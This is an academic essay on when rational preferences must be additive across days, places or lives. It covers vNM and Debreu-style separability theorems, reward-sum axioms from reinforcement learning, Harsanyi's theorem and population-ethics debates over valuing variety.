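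*Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (Samuelson 1952) argues that the prizes in a lottery cannot affect one another's value because they are mutually exclusive. *Univariate Versus Bivariate Strong Independence* (Selden 2013) summarizes the reasoning with a coin, noting that if one side comes up, the other cannot. Suppose an agent will get BBB if a coin lands tails and can choose between ABA and AAA if it lands heads. The possibility of BBB gives the agent no reason to change its preference between ABA and AAA. If the coin lands heads, BBB never happens, so the days of B in BBB cannot provide a change from the days of A in AAA.

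Goods that an agent has together can affect one another's value, and Samuelson's argument allows for this. His paper took up the economist Herman Wold's example of lottery tickets that entitle their holders to weekly quantities of milk and wine. Selden shows that if an agent's preferences between such tickets satisfy independence and some standard conditions, they can be represented by the expected value of a function W(wine, milk). This function must increase with the amount of each good, but it need not be a sum of separate values for wine and milk.

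For instance, W could be the square root of the number of glasses of wine times the square root of the number of glasses of milk. Nine glasses of wine and one of milk are then worth 3 × 1 = 3, and so are one glass of wine and nine of milk. Five of each are worth 5, so the agent prefers the balanced week to either of the others. A coin toss between the two unbalanced weeks is worth (3 + 3)/2 = 3, the same as either one.

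Selden also considers an agent that takes the averages before multiplying. It finds the expected square root of the amount of each drink, wine and milk, and multiplies the two results. It still scores a week with nine glasses of one drink and one of the other at 3. But for a coin toss between the two unbalanced weeks, both averages are (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the toss scores 2 × 2 = 4, and the agent would rather toss the coin than have either week for certain. It values the toss as if it could get the nine glasses of wine from heads together with the nine glasses of milk from tails. Selden shows, with different quantities, that this way of scoring lotteries violates independence.

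Samuelson's argument therefore doesn't support separability across days or places. In the A/B example, if Tuesday will have A whatever the agent chooses for Monday, that makes B the better choice for Monday. Places and lives are like days in this respect, since all parts of a world exist in the same outcome.

Separable preferences can be rational too. Without the bonus for change, the agent in the A/B example would rank AAA first and would be just as coherent. But the four axioms alone do not require it to give up the bonus. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a further axiom, beyond the vNM axioms, to show that an agent's utility is a running total of rewards, one for each step it takes.

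## The further assumptions that turn utility into a sum

An agent can satisfy all four vNM axioms without its utility being a sum over days, places or lives. Several theorems each add an assumption that makes utility such a sum. Some of these assumptions are about the ranking of sure outcomes, some about lotteries, and some about histories that unfold one step at a time. The A/B agent violates nearly all of them, but its utility is still a sum, though of a less obvious kind.

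### Separable preferences

The economist Gérard Debreu published the best-known theorem in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960). The theorem assumes that preferences are separable, a condition that *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) traces to Wassily Leontief in 1947.

Debreu's theorem also assumes that the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, that the possible contents of each location form a continuum (such as amounts of wine), and that at least three locations matter to the agent. There are then functions v₁, …, vₙ, one for each location, such that the agent prefers one outcome to another exactly when the first has the larger total

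v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ).

We can multiply all the functions by the same positive number, or add a constant to any of them, but no other change to the functions preserves the ranking. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) notes that the converse also holds, so an agent that ranks outcomes by such a total has separable preferences.

Two locations are not enough. Suppose someone can drink up to two glasses of wine on Saturday and up to two on Sunday, and ranks the possible weekends by these scores:

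| | None on Sunday | One on Sunday | Two on Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on Saturday | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| One on Saturday | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Two on Saturday | 2 | 3 | 5 |

She prefers more wine on either day, whatever she drinks on the other, so her preferences are separable. But no sum of a Saturday value and a Sunday value produces this ranking. She is indifferent between one glass on Saturday and one on Sunday, so a sum would have to give the first glass the same value on both days. She is also indifferent between the three ways of drinking two glasses, so the second glass on either day would have to add as much as the first. Two glasses on Saturday and one on Sunday would then be as good as one on Saturday and two on Sunday, but she prefers the second option, by 4 to 3.

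A further assumption, called the hexagon condition, is needed to exclude such cases when there are only two locations. *A Theory of Network Games Part 1* (2026) points out that the condition follows from separability when there are three. To see why, suppose we add a Monday on which the drinker may get a treat exactly as good as one glass on Saturday, and so also as good as one glass on Sunday. Separability lets us swap the treat with either glass, whatever happens on the remaining day.

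Two glasses on Saturday are as good as one on each day, and we can exchange Sunday's glass for the treat. The second glass on Saturday is therefore worth the same as the treat, and by the same reasoning so is the second glass on Sunday. If the drinker starts with two glasses on Saturday and one on Sunday, she can exchange Saturday's second glass for the treat, then the treat for a second glass on Sunday. She ends up with one glass on Saturday and two on Sunday. Neither exchange made her better or worse off, so she cannot prefer the second weekend to the first.

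The theorem doesn't apply directly to the A/B example, because a day holds either A or B and nothing in between. *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (Fishburn, 1970) uses a stronger condition for finite cases like this. It concerns two lists of histories in which each outcome appears equally often on each day, with each history in the first list paired with a different one in the second. The condition rules out liking every history in the first list at least as much as its partner and at least one of them more. A ranking of finitely many histories can be represented by a sum of daily utilities if and only if it meets this condition for lists of every length.

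The A/B agent violates this condition with lists of only two sequences. The list AB, BA has one A and one B on each day, and so does the list AA, BB, but the agent prefers AB to AA and BA to BB. Fishburn thought the best way to check whether a sum is appropriate was to look for violations like this one. He warned that additive utilities may not exist even when they would be convenient for analysis.

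### Lotteries with the same odds on each day

Debreu's total ranks sure outcomes correctly, but the vNM utility function might be any increasing function of it. Take an agent with no bonus for change that counts 10 for each day of A and 9 for each day of B. Its three-day totals run from 27 for BBB to 30 for AAA. Suppose its utility is the square root of the total minus 27:

| Days of A | Total | Utility |
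|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 29 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 28 | 1 |
| 0 | 27 | 0 |

Each further unit of the total adds less utility than the one before, so the function is concave and the agent is risk-averse. A coin toss between AAA and BBB has an average total of 28.5 but an expected utility of 0.87. The agent therefore prefers ABB for certain, although its total is lower, at 28. An agent that maximized the expected total would choose the toss. Both agents still rank sure outcomes the same way, with AAA best, because a larger total always has a larger square root.

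For the vNM utility itself to be a sum, the agent's preferences over lotteries must meet a condition. In *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, Fishburn (1965) proved that indifference between certain pairs of lotteries that give the same odds at each location is enough. Fishburn's 1970 book shows that we need to check only lotteries with two equally likely prizes. One of its examples compares two lotteries over income in two years. The first gives an even chance of a low income in both years or a high income in both. The second gives an even chance of low then high or high then low. Both lotteries give the same odds of a low or high income in each year, but Fishburn suspected that many people would prefer the second.

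The A/B agent also breaks Fishburn's condition. A coin toss between AA and BB gives an even chance of A on each day, and so does a coin toss between AB and BA. But the first is worth (20 + 18)/2 = 19 to the agent, and the second is worth (24 + 24)/2 = 24. Since this agent is coherent, satisfying the vNM axioms does not guarantee satisfying Fishburn's condition.

The proof for two days shows what the condition does. Let x and y stand for anything that could fill the first and second day. A toss between xy and AA gives the same odds on each day as a toss between xA and Ay, so an agent that meets the condition is indifferent between them. Their expected utilities are then equal, and rearranging gives

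u(xy) = u(xA) + [u(Ay) − u(AA)].

The first term depends only on the first day and the term in brackets only on the second, so u is a sum over days. Repeating the step extends the result to any number of days. For the A/B agent, the formula would give BB a utility of 24 + 24 − 20 = 28, which is 10 too high. Fishburn's theorem does not assume continuity across contents, and it works with two locations or with locations that can hold only two things.

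An agent can break the condition without wanting variety. The cautious agent would also choose the toss between AB and BA, because it gives a total of 19 for certain, while the toss between AA and BB gives 20 or 18. When it has to gamble, it prefers a bad day to be paired with a good one, but if it can choose a history directly, it chooses AA.

In *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets*, Megiddo (2023) describes a similar agent that chooses twice between $400 and an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. Its utility is the logarithm of its total winnings plus one. In the second round, it takes the $400 if it has already won $400, but gambles if it has won $1,000. If it added separate utilities for each round, it would make the same second choice whatever it had won. Megiddo concludes that utility cannot be additive over rounds. This is true of agents that care about their total winnings and value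 each further dollar less. Megiddo also observes that if every dollar is worth the same, the first prize has no effect on the second choice.

### Between a sum and no structure

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa studied a weaker condition, called utility independence, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Under this condition, an agent's ranking of lotteries over some attributes doesn't change when the other attributes do. If this holds for every group of attributes, the utility function is a sum or a product of separate functions, up to a change of scale.

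*Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) gives an example in which utility is not a sum. An agent values being both healthy and wealthy more than the sum of their separate values. The agent assigns expected utilities of 2 and 2.5 to two lotteries that an additive agent would consider equally good.

Fishburn and Keeney (1975), in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, derived three possible forms from weaker versions of this condition: additive, multiplicative and quasi-additive. The last two contain products of values at different locations. We can write the two-day A/B utility with such a product. Let a be 1 if the first day holds A and 0 if it holds B, and let b do the same for the second day. Then

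u = 18 + 6a + 6b − 10ab.

Having A rather than B on the first day adds 6 − 10b, which is 6 if the agent has B on the second day and −4 if it has A. The product therefore reverses the agent's preference about the first day, which violates utility independence.

Fishburn and Keeney also showed that if utility has no upper or lower limit, each of the three forms either leads to a reversal of preferences over some attributes or reduces to a sum. In that case, an agent that meets their conditions and never reverses its preferences must have an additive utility function. The formula above suggests why. If b could take any positive or negative value, any nonzero coefficient of ab would make the effect of a change sign somewhere. If the agent's utility has limits, a product can remain without causing a reversal.

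### Histories that unfold step by step

The economist Tjalling Koopmans studied a condition on time called stationarity. In the version that Fishburn uses, there is some fixed thing that we can move from the last day of two histories to the first, pushing everything else back a day, without changing which history is better. Together with Debreu's assumptions, this makes the total

v(x₁) + π·v(x₂) + π²·v(x₃) + …,

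where the same function v applies on every day and π is a positive constant. If π is less than 1, the agent discounts later days. Discounting changes how much each day counts but not what is best on it, so an agent of this kind that prefers A on the first day also prefers A on the hundredth.

In these theorems, each day's outcome can be chosen independently of the others. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh instead consider histories made of transitions between states, where each transition must start in the state where the previous one ended, so they needed different axioms. The weaker of these, memorylessness, requires that the past not change how the agent ranks possible futures. Formally, L ≽ M exactly when τ·L ≽ τ·M, where τ is any history that could come before both lotteries and the dot means "followed by".

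With the vNM axioms, memorylessness implies that

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)·u(τ),

where t is the first transition, τ is the rest of the history, and a history with no transitions has a utility of 0. Each transition has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) that applies to everything after it.

The proof fixes t and compares two scores for each lottery L that could follow it: u(L), the utility of L on its own, and u(t·L), the utility of L with t in front. By memorylessness, both scores give the same ranking of the lotteries. Since vNM utilities are unique up to a positive affine transformation, u(t·L) = m(t)u(L) + r(t), where m(t) is positive and both m(t) and r(t) are the same for every L.

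This form still permits a varied best history. Suppose that A has a reward of 10 and a multiplier of 1, while B is a day of training with a reward of 9 and a multiplier of 1.5. Then BA has a utility of 9 + 1.5 × 10 = 24, while AA has a utility of 20. A is the better last day whatever came before it, as memorylessness requires, but B is the better first day because it increases the value of the next one. Memorylessness allows this because it only prevents the past from affecting how the agent ranks futures.

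To remove the multiplier, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a stronger axiom they call additivity. Suppose an agent is choosing between two gambles on the same coin flip, and on heads both lead to histories with the same opening. Replacing that opening with another in both gambles must not change the agent's preference, even if the gambles have different outcomes on tails.

Let τ be a history whose utility is not 0, and let t be a transition that could come before it. Compare these two gambles:

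| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | τ | nothing |
| Second gamble | nothing | τ |

The coin is fair, so the gambles are equally good. By the additivity axiom, they remain equally good if we put t in front of whatever happens on heads. The first gamble then gives t·τ or nothing, and the second gives t or τ, so

½[r(t) + m(t)·u(τ)] = ½r(t) + ½u(τ).

Cancelling the rewards leaves m(t)·u(τ) = u(τ). Since u(τ) is not 0, m(t) must be 1, so the utility of a history is the sum of its rewards. The agent that values training violates the axiom because the two days are worth more to it in the same history. It values an even chance of BA or nothing at 12, but an even chance of B or A at only 9.5.

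Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, examined a related claim from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from numerical rewards. The claim, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed, is that we can think of all goals as maximizing the expected total of a reward. Bowling and colleagues add one axiom to those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, called temporal γ-indifference. For each step t there must be a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for all lotteries L and M,

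1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·L) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · M ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·M) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · L.

In terms of utility, this means that

u(t·L) − u(t·M) = γ(t)·[u(L) − u(M)].

Putting t in front of two lotteries may reduce the difference between them, but may not increase or reverse it. If γ(t) is always 1, the agent maximizes a plain total. If it is always 0.9, the agent gives each step a tenth less weight than the one before.

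In the A/B example, a single day of A is better than a single day of B by 10 − 9 = 1. When both follow a day of A, the difference is 20 − 24 = −4, so γ would have to be −4. When both follow a day of B, the difference is 24 − 18 = 6, so γ would have to be 6, and neither number is between 0 and 1.

### Adding over transitions

Bowling and colleagues point out that their extra axiom is unnecessary if rewards can depend on the whole history. We can then define the reward for each step as the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. For ABA, the rewards are 10, 14 and 15, which add up to 39. Any utility function over histories is a sum in this sense, so we learn nothing about what the agent wants by calling it a sum. The axiom is needed to make the reward depend only on the latest step.

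In the A/B example, the rewards depend only on today and yesterday:

| | A today | B today |
|---|---|---|
| A yesterday | 10 | 14 |
| B yesterday | 15 | 9 |

The first day has no day before it, so it adds 10 for A or 9 for B. If the state of the world includes which of the two the agent currently has, each number in the table is the reward for a transition between states. The utility of a history is then a sum over its transitions, but not over its days.

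Fishburn's book also has a condition for sums of this kind. The agent must be indifferent between lotteries that give the same odds of each outcome on every pair of neighbouring days. For example, a toss between AAA and BAB gives an even chance of AA or BA on the first two days and an even chance of AA or AB on the last two. So does a toss between AAB and BAA. The A/B agent values the first toss at (30 + 38)/2 = 34 and the second at (34 + 34)/2 = 34, as the condition requires.

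If the agent is maximizing a sum after all, we might expect it to repeat the transition with the highest reward. That is the change from B to A, at 15, but the agent can't make it twice in a row, because it has to return to B first. It must therefore compare loops:

| Repeated pattern | Average reward per day |
|---|---|
| A | 10 |
| B | 9 |
| AB | 14.5 |
| AAB | 13 |
| ABB | 12.67 |

The best long-run plan is to alternate A and B. In general, if there are finitely many states and the rewards never change, some loop that visits no state twice has the highest average reward. An agent with a long future can do no better on average than to repeat that loop. The A/B agent's days vary, but each two-day stretch is the same as the last. The agent likes change, but it won't seek a third kind of day, even if one is available, unless that day would raise the loop's average reward.

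Other tastes for variety require more memory. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) shows how to find the least information about the past that an agent needs. Two histories go in the same group if they end in the same physical state, the agent is indifferent between them under every plan for the future, and they remain equivalent after any further step they share. If we count only the utility still to come, the A/B agent needs two groups, one for histories ending in A and one for those ending in B.

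Haskell covers many cases between no memory and a complete record of the past. Someone used to a high standard of living might enjoy today's consumption less, and a single number for the strength of the habit could replace the whole history. An agent that gets a bonus the first time it tries something needs a list of what it has already tried. With ten things to try over a hundred days, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible histories but only 1,024 possible lists. Once the state includes the list, this agent's utility is again a sum over transitions. However, no loop can earn the bonus repeatedly, because the list never gets shorter. After the agent has tried all ten things, it has no reason to vary its days and repeats the best one.

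### When a uniform outcome is best

A uniform outcome is best if the agent's preferences are separable across locations, its local values are the same everywhere, and each additional copy takes no more resources to make than the last. The agent must also have enough resources to fill every location with its favourite thing.

To see why, take the agent without a bonus for change and a history such as BAB. Because the agent's preferences are separable and local values are the same every day, A is better than B on any day, whatever the other days hold. Replacing the first B with A gives AAB, which is better than BAB, and replacing the last B gives AAA, which is better still. Any other history can be improved in the same way, replacing one B at a time, until it becomes AAA. The argument uses transitivity but none of the axioms about lotteries, so it also applies to the cautious agent.

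It doesn't require a sum either. Fishburn's book has a condition called persistence, which requires only that the ranking of things on a single day be the same every day and never depend on the other days. Suppose the bonus for each change is 0.4 instead of 5. With A on the third day, the agent would rather begin with AB than BA (29.8 against 29.4), but with B on the third day, it would rather begin with BA (28.8 against 28.4). Its preferences are therefore not separable for pairs of days, and no sum over days represents them. But A is still better than B on any single day, because replacing A with B loses 1 and adds at most 0.8 in bonuses, so AAA is still the best history. Fishburn mentions a desire for variety as a reason why persistence might fail, and it fails here if the bonus is above 0.5.

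If local values differ, even an additive agent may choose a varied history. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 today, and its value halves with each day of delay. Work is worth 0.3 today and loses only a tenth of its value per day. The agent adds up both kinds of value over an endless future:

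| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on, because play is worth more today (0.5 against 0.3) but work is worth more tomorrow (0.27 against 0.25). An agent that repeats this calculation every morning plays every day and gets the worst result in the table. To follow the best plan, it has to remember that it has already played. Pitis proposes adding information about the past to the state, which requires one extra parameter for each objective.

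When resources are limited, the best outcome also depends on how much each option uses. The civilization choosing between contented and adventurous lives did better with a mixture once further contented lives required more resources. A mixture can also be best when each option's resource use is constant, if the number of locations is fixed and the agent has too few resources to fill them all with its favourite thing. Suppose the agent without a bonus for change has 5 units of resources for three days, and each day of A uses 2 units while each day of B uses 1. AAA would need 6 units, so the best the agent can do is two days of A and one of B. If it could instead create as many days as its resources allowed, it would use them all on B, which gives more value per unit, and the world would be uniform again.

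When locations hold amounts of something, the best allocation also depends on the price at each location. Echenique (2019), in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*, considers a consumer who adds up the same concave function of the amount at every location. This consumer buys more for one location than for another only if the price there is no higher. Suppose the value at each of two locations is the square root of the amount, and the consumer has 12 units to spend. If the price is 1 at both, the best choice is to buy 6 for each. If the price at the second location rises to 2, the best choice is 8 for the first and 2 for the second, which gives a total value of about 4.24, while buying 4 for each would give only 4. The consumer has no preference for unequal amounts, so the difference comes entirely from the prices.

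The three conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a uniform outcome to be best. If each change subtracted 5 instead of adding 5, AAA would have a utility of 30 and ABA a utility of 19. The agent's preferences would still not be separable, because it would prefer B to A on a day between two days of B. But it would choose AAA, because it would value uniformity itself.

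## The case that value should be separable

Coherent preferences need not be separable, as the A/B agent shows. Some philosophers and economists accept this but think good values are separable, at least when the locations are lives. On this view, ranking worlds partly by their variety is a moral mistake, even if the ranking satisfies all the vNM axioms.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Utilitarians hold that the best world is the one with the most total well-being. According to *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025), utilitarianism's best-known defenders, from John Stuart Mill to Richard Hare, took for granted that well-being should be added up. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi used the vNM axioms to argue for adding it up.

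Harsanyi assumed that each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms, and that the moral ranking of lotteries does too. He then linked the rankings with a principle now known as *Ex-Ante Pareto*: if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that the moral ranking maximizes the expected value of

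V = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ,

where the sum runs over people, uᵢ is the utility function of person i, and each weight wᵢ is positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with an example involving two people and fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each has a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ann's utility for an apple is 0.5, and Bob's for a strawberry is 0.75. On the moral scale, giving each of them a banana has a utility of 1, and giving each a coconut has a utility of 0. Suppose that giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut has a moral utility of 0.4, and the reverse has a moral utility of 0.6. We want to find x, the moral utility of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

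For Ann, an apple is exactly as good as a 0.5 chance of a banana and otherwise a coconut. If Bob gets a coconut either way, only Ann's view matters, so an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob has a moral utility of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. In the same way, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob has a moral utility of 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. Now compare two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared luck | Ann apple, Bob strawberry | both coconuts |
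| Opposite luck | Ann apple, Bob coconut | Ann coconut, Bob strawberry |

Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so by Ex-Ante Pareto they are equally good overall. Their expected moral utilities must be equal:

½x + ½ · 0 = ½ · 0.2 + ½ · 0.45.

So x = 0.65, which is 0.4 times Ann's utility plus 0.6 times Bob's.

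Fishburn's theorem about days relied on the same kind of indifference. The A/B agent could reject that indifference because a day has no interests, but when the locations are people, Ex-Ante Pareto requires it.

Valuing variety for its own sake conflicts with this principle. Suppose Ann and Bob could each be a painter or a sailor, and both lives are equally good for both of them. One coin toss makes them both painters or both sailors, while another makes one of them a painter and the other a sailor. Someone who values variety prefers the second toss, although it is no better for either of them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention critics who accept Pareto for outcomes that are certain and reject it only for lotteries. That would not remove the conflict, because someone who values variety also prefers one painter and one sailor to two painters when no coin is involved.

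### What the weighted sum leaves open

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Thomas (2016) explains in *Topics in Population Ethics* that Harsanyi used Anonymity to make them equal, which makes sense only if we can compare one person's well-being with another's.

The utilities in the sum might also not measure well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection" to Harsanyi's case for utilitarianism. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with a well-being of 25 each have a total utility of 10 and a total well-being of 50. If one had 64 and the other had nothing, their total utility would be only 8, but their total well-being would be 64. Adding utilities, as the theorem requires, would therefore not be the same as adding well-being.

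A person's utility may also depend on what other people's lives are like. Suppose Ann and Bob would each get 10 from being a painter or 9 from being a sailor, plus 5 from the company of someone different. Two painters have a total utility of 20, while a painter and a sailor have 10 + 9 + 5 + 5 = 29. The varied world is better, and Ex-Ante Pareto holds because the variety benefits the people in it. A reader of Forethought's replies to comments on the Saturation View distinguished this case from a denial of separability, on the grounds that separability concerns how much a given level of welfare counts and allows that level to depend on a person's surroundings.

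Saving every value this way would be too easy. Broome's *The value of living longer* gives the example of biodiversity. A theorist could divide its value into arbitrary shares, give one to each person, and call the shares part of their well-being. Broome accepts this only if there is an independent reason to think that biodiversity is part of each person's well-being. Otherwise we would need to know the total value before we could work out the shares. He thinks the move succeeds for equality, because unfairness is bad for the people who suffer it. For variety, the case is plausible among neighbours, but much harder to make for people in distant galaxies who will never learn of one another.

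### Why lives and not times

Broome defends the separability of lives with what he calls the principle of personal good, on which the value of a population depends only on how well off each person is. We can then value each life on its own and combine the results:

G = v(g₁, …, gₙ),

where gᵢ is the well-being of person i over their whole life, and v increases with each of them.

This doesn't yet make value a sum. Suppose we score a world by its total well-being minus half the gap between the best-off and the worst-off person. Making anyone better off always raises the score, as Broome's condition requires. But if a third person is at 5, the score is higher when the other two are at 5 and 5 than when they are at 4 and 7 (15 against 14.5). If the third person is at 100, the score is higher when they are at 4 and 7 (63 against 62.5). How we rank the options for two people therefore depends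 on the third person's well-being, so the preferences are not separable in the full sense. Harsanyi's theorem excludes this score because it also applies Pareto to lotteries.

Broome rejects the separability of times. He compares two countries in which exactly two people are alive at every moment, all equally well off, but people in one country live twice as long as people in the other. The countries are equally good at every moment, so if we could value each moment separately, they would have to be equally good overall. But most people think it is better to live longer.

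We might try to fix this by counting life expectancy as part of a person's well-being at each moment. Broome tests the idea by comparing a country where everyone lives for two years with one where some people live for three years and others for one. In each country, two people are alive at any time, and their life expectancies add up to four years (2 + 2 or 3 + 1). The method therefore still rates the countries equally, although the average life lasts two years in the first and only a year and a half in the second. It counts long-lived people too often because they are alive at more moments.

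Someone can therefore agree with Broome and still prefer change from day to day. The A/B agent's locations are days, and if all those days belong to one life, the separability of lives does not require the agent to prefer AAA to ABA.

### The ancient Egyptians

Harsanyi's theorem covers a fixed set of people. When the same people exist whatever we do, total and average well-being rank worlds the same way. The two rankings can differ when our choices affect how many people exist, and Thomas notes that Harsanyi favoured the average in such cases.

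The average view faces an objection that Jeff McMahan raised in 1981 and Derek Parfit illustrated with ancient Egypt in 1984. Suppose a couple could have a child with a welfare of 8. On the average view, having the child would make the world better if everyone else who ever lives has an average welfare of 7, and worse if the average is 9. That average includes the ancient Egyptians, and the objection is that their welfare should have no bearing on whether the couple has the child.

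The objection applies to non-separable views more generally. For populations of different sizes, separability requires that adding the same unaffected people to two populations never changes which is better. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears 2023) gives an example in which the average view violates this. If ten people already have a welfare of 10, adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding two people at 1 lowers it to 8.5. The average view therefore ranks adding one person with a bad life above adding two people with good lives. If nobody else existed, it would rank the two options the other way.

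The philosopher Kalle Grill tried to avoid the problem by averaging only over people born at about the same time and then adding up the averages. Tarsney and colleagues reply that an ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would still need to know about the Egyptians of her day, whom she could never reach. Grill's view can also imply that an outcome is better even though everyone is worse off. Suppose two people born in the first period have welfares of 10 and 6, and one born in the second has 2. The averages are 8 and 2, for a total of 10. If the person with 6 is instead born in the second period and everyone's welfare is 1 lower, the averages are 9 and 3, for a total of 12.

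Tarsney and colleagues think someone can be troubled by the Egyptians without accepting full separability. An egalitarian might care about inequality only between people who trade with one another or belong to the same political community. The welfare of a child's future neighbours would then bear on whether to have the child, which seems much less strange than letting the Egyptians' welfare affect the decision. A defender of variety could claim that similarity is also a relation that matters, and the Saturation View makes distant lives relevant only when they resemble the new ones. But the view implies that someone with a deep and happy life would add almost nothing to the value of the world if enough similar people lived in galaxies that nobody here could ever observe, which critics find hard to believe.

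### Critical levels

Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proved that full separability between lives leaves few options. Tarsney and colleagues list the other assumptions as Anonymity, completeness, Pareto and continuity. Together they imply that the value of a population has the form

V = Σ [g(wᵢ) − g(c)],

where the sum runs over everyone who ever lives, wᵢ is a person's lifetime welfare, g is an increasing function, and c is a fixed critical level. Thornley, in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, describes such views by their treatment of an extra life, which makes a population better only if its welfare is above c. The total view is the case in which c is 0 and g leaves welfare unchanged. If g is concave, benefits to the worse-off count for more.

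Debreu's theorem helps to explain the result. If at least three people exist, separability and continuity make the value of a fixed population a sum of one function per person, and Anonymity makes the function the same for everyone. If adding a life at some level c makes one population neither better nor worse, then by separability the same is true for every other population. We can therefore compare populations of different sizes. For example, if c is 5 and g leaves welfare unchanged, three people at 9 are exactly as good as the same three people plus two more at 5, who together have a total of 37. Five people at 8 have a total of 40, so they are better. The formula gives the same ranking, with 3 × (9 − 5) = 12 for the smaller population and 5 × (8 − 5) = 15 for the larger.

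On these views variety doesn't matter, because only levels of welfare do. Giving up Anonymity would not change this. Suppose a world contains one mathematician, and we can add either a second mathematician or a painter who is equally well off. Someone who values variety would add the painter, but would add the mathematician if the person already there were a painter. The choice therefore depends on someone it doesn't affect. MacAskill accepts this in Forethought's draft, where he argues that the intuition in favour of Variety is an intuition against separability.

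Broome arrived at a critical-level view in his book *Weighing Lives* (2004). Cullity's review, also titled *Weighing Lives*, explains that Broome adds up the amounts by which people's lifetime well-being exceeds a "neutral level for adding a life". This also gives longevity a value. If each year of life is worth 10 and the neutral level is 5, one person who lives for two years contributes 20 − 5 = 15, while two people who live for one year each contribute only 5 + 5 = 10.

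Broome acknowledges that the view has problems. With a neutral level of 0, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than any given population of people with wonderful lives. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Raising the neutral level makes this conclusion easier to accept but creates another problem. With a neutral level of 5, someone in agony at −94 contributes −99, while a hundred people at 4 contribute −100, so adding the hundred people is worse than adding the person in agony.

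A range of neutral levels, say from 0 to 10, is meant to avoid both problems. Adding a person within that range can't always leave the world exactly as good, because if three people are at 10, adding a fourth at 10 is clearly better than adding one at 1. Broome therefore considers treating the range as vague, so that one world is better only if it is better at every level in the range. Cullity compares four people at 10, 10, 5 and 5 with three people at 10, 10 and 1. The four-person world seems clearly better, and its total is higher, 30 against 21, if the neutral level is 0. But if the neutral level is 10, its total is lower, −10 against −9, so neither world is better overall. Broome concludes that any acceptable compromise will be counterintuitive to some degree.

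### Variety that benefits nobody

Elliott Thornley's objection to the Saturation View is that moving from Homogeneity to Variety harms someone and benefits nobody. This objection doesn't depend on the theory about the size of populations. In the example of the painter, the sailor and the mathematician, the painter loses 2 units of welfare in the move. We could tell the painter that the universe is now more varied, but nobody in it is better off. Thornley added that even someone who chose Variety wouldn't care about the extra variety if they had to live in that world. He agreed with Nick Bostrom that we should ask how good a utopia is to live in rather than how interesting it is to look at.

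In his Forethought replies, MacAskill answers that the value of variety was always a claim about the pattern of value in a world, not about making each person better off. A strict Pareto principle would also exclude any value that the natural environment, art or knowledge has beyond benefiting someone. This shows that Thornley's principle has wide consequences, but it will not persuade someone who accepts those consequences.

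*The reified referent*, a forum post that extends Thornley's objection, does accept them, and denies that biodiversity or truth has value apart from anyone's experience. It describes two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, one of them has a foot massage and the other eats a wonderful meal. In a second world, both eat the meal. All the experiences are equally good, and neither person has any reason to prefer one world to the other, yet the Saturation View ranks the world with the massage higher. The post admits to finding one rejoinder puzzling, which is that nobody experiences the total either. It answers that a sum at least counts only things that people feel, whereas a discount for similarity depends on a relation nobody feels. A commenter replied that the decision to add welfare rather than average it is also made from outside, since no one experiences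 that choice.

MacAskill also compares lives with moments. If he chose a life of many different wonderful experiences over endless repetition of his best moment, some moments would be less good than they could have been. Objecting on behalf of those moments would misunderstand the value of the whole life. If variety can justify such losses within a life, he argues, it might also justify similar losses across lives.

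Broome's position offers a way to resist this comparison. When someone accepts a worse day for a better life, the person who bears the loss also gets the benefit. Cullity gives the related example of Nelson Mandela, whose life may have been better for him because he triumphed over his years in prison. The painter who gives up 2 units of welfare for a more varied universe doesn't get a better life in return.

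MacAskill answers that the boundaries between people may not matter morally. He suggests thinking of all beings as parts of one collective person, so that what happens in other lives can affect the value of mine. But utilitarians who deny that these boundaries matter can instead treat every moment of experience as separate from every other. Broome calls this a "disuniting" approach, and it leads most naturally to the total view. Doubts about the boundaries between people therefore don't support variety unless we also have a reason to unite lives rather than divide them into moments.

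### A hundred films and a hundred strangers

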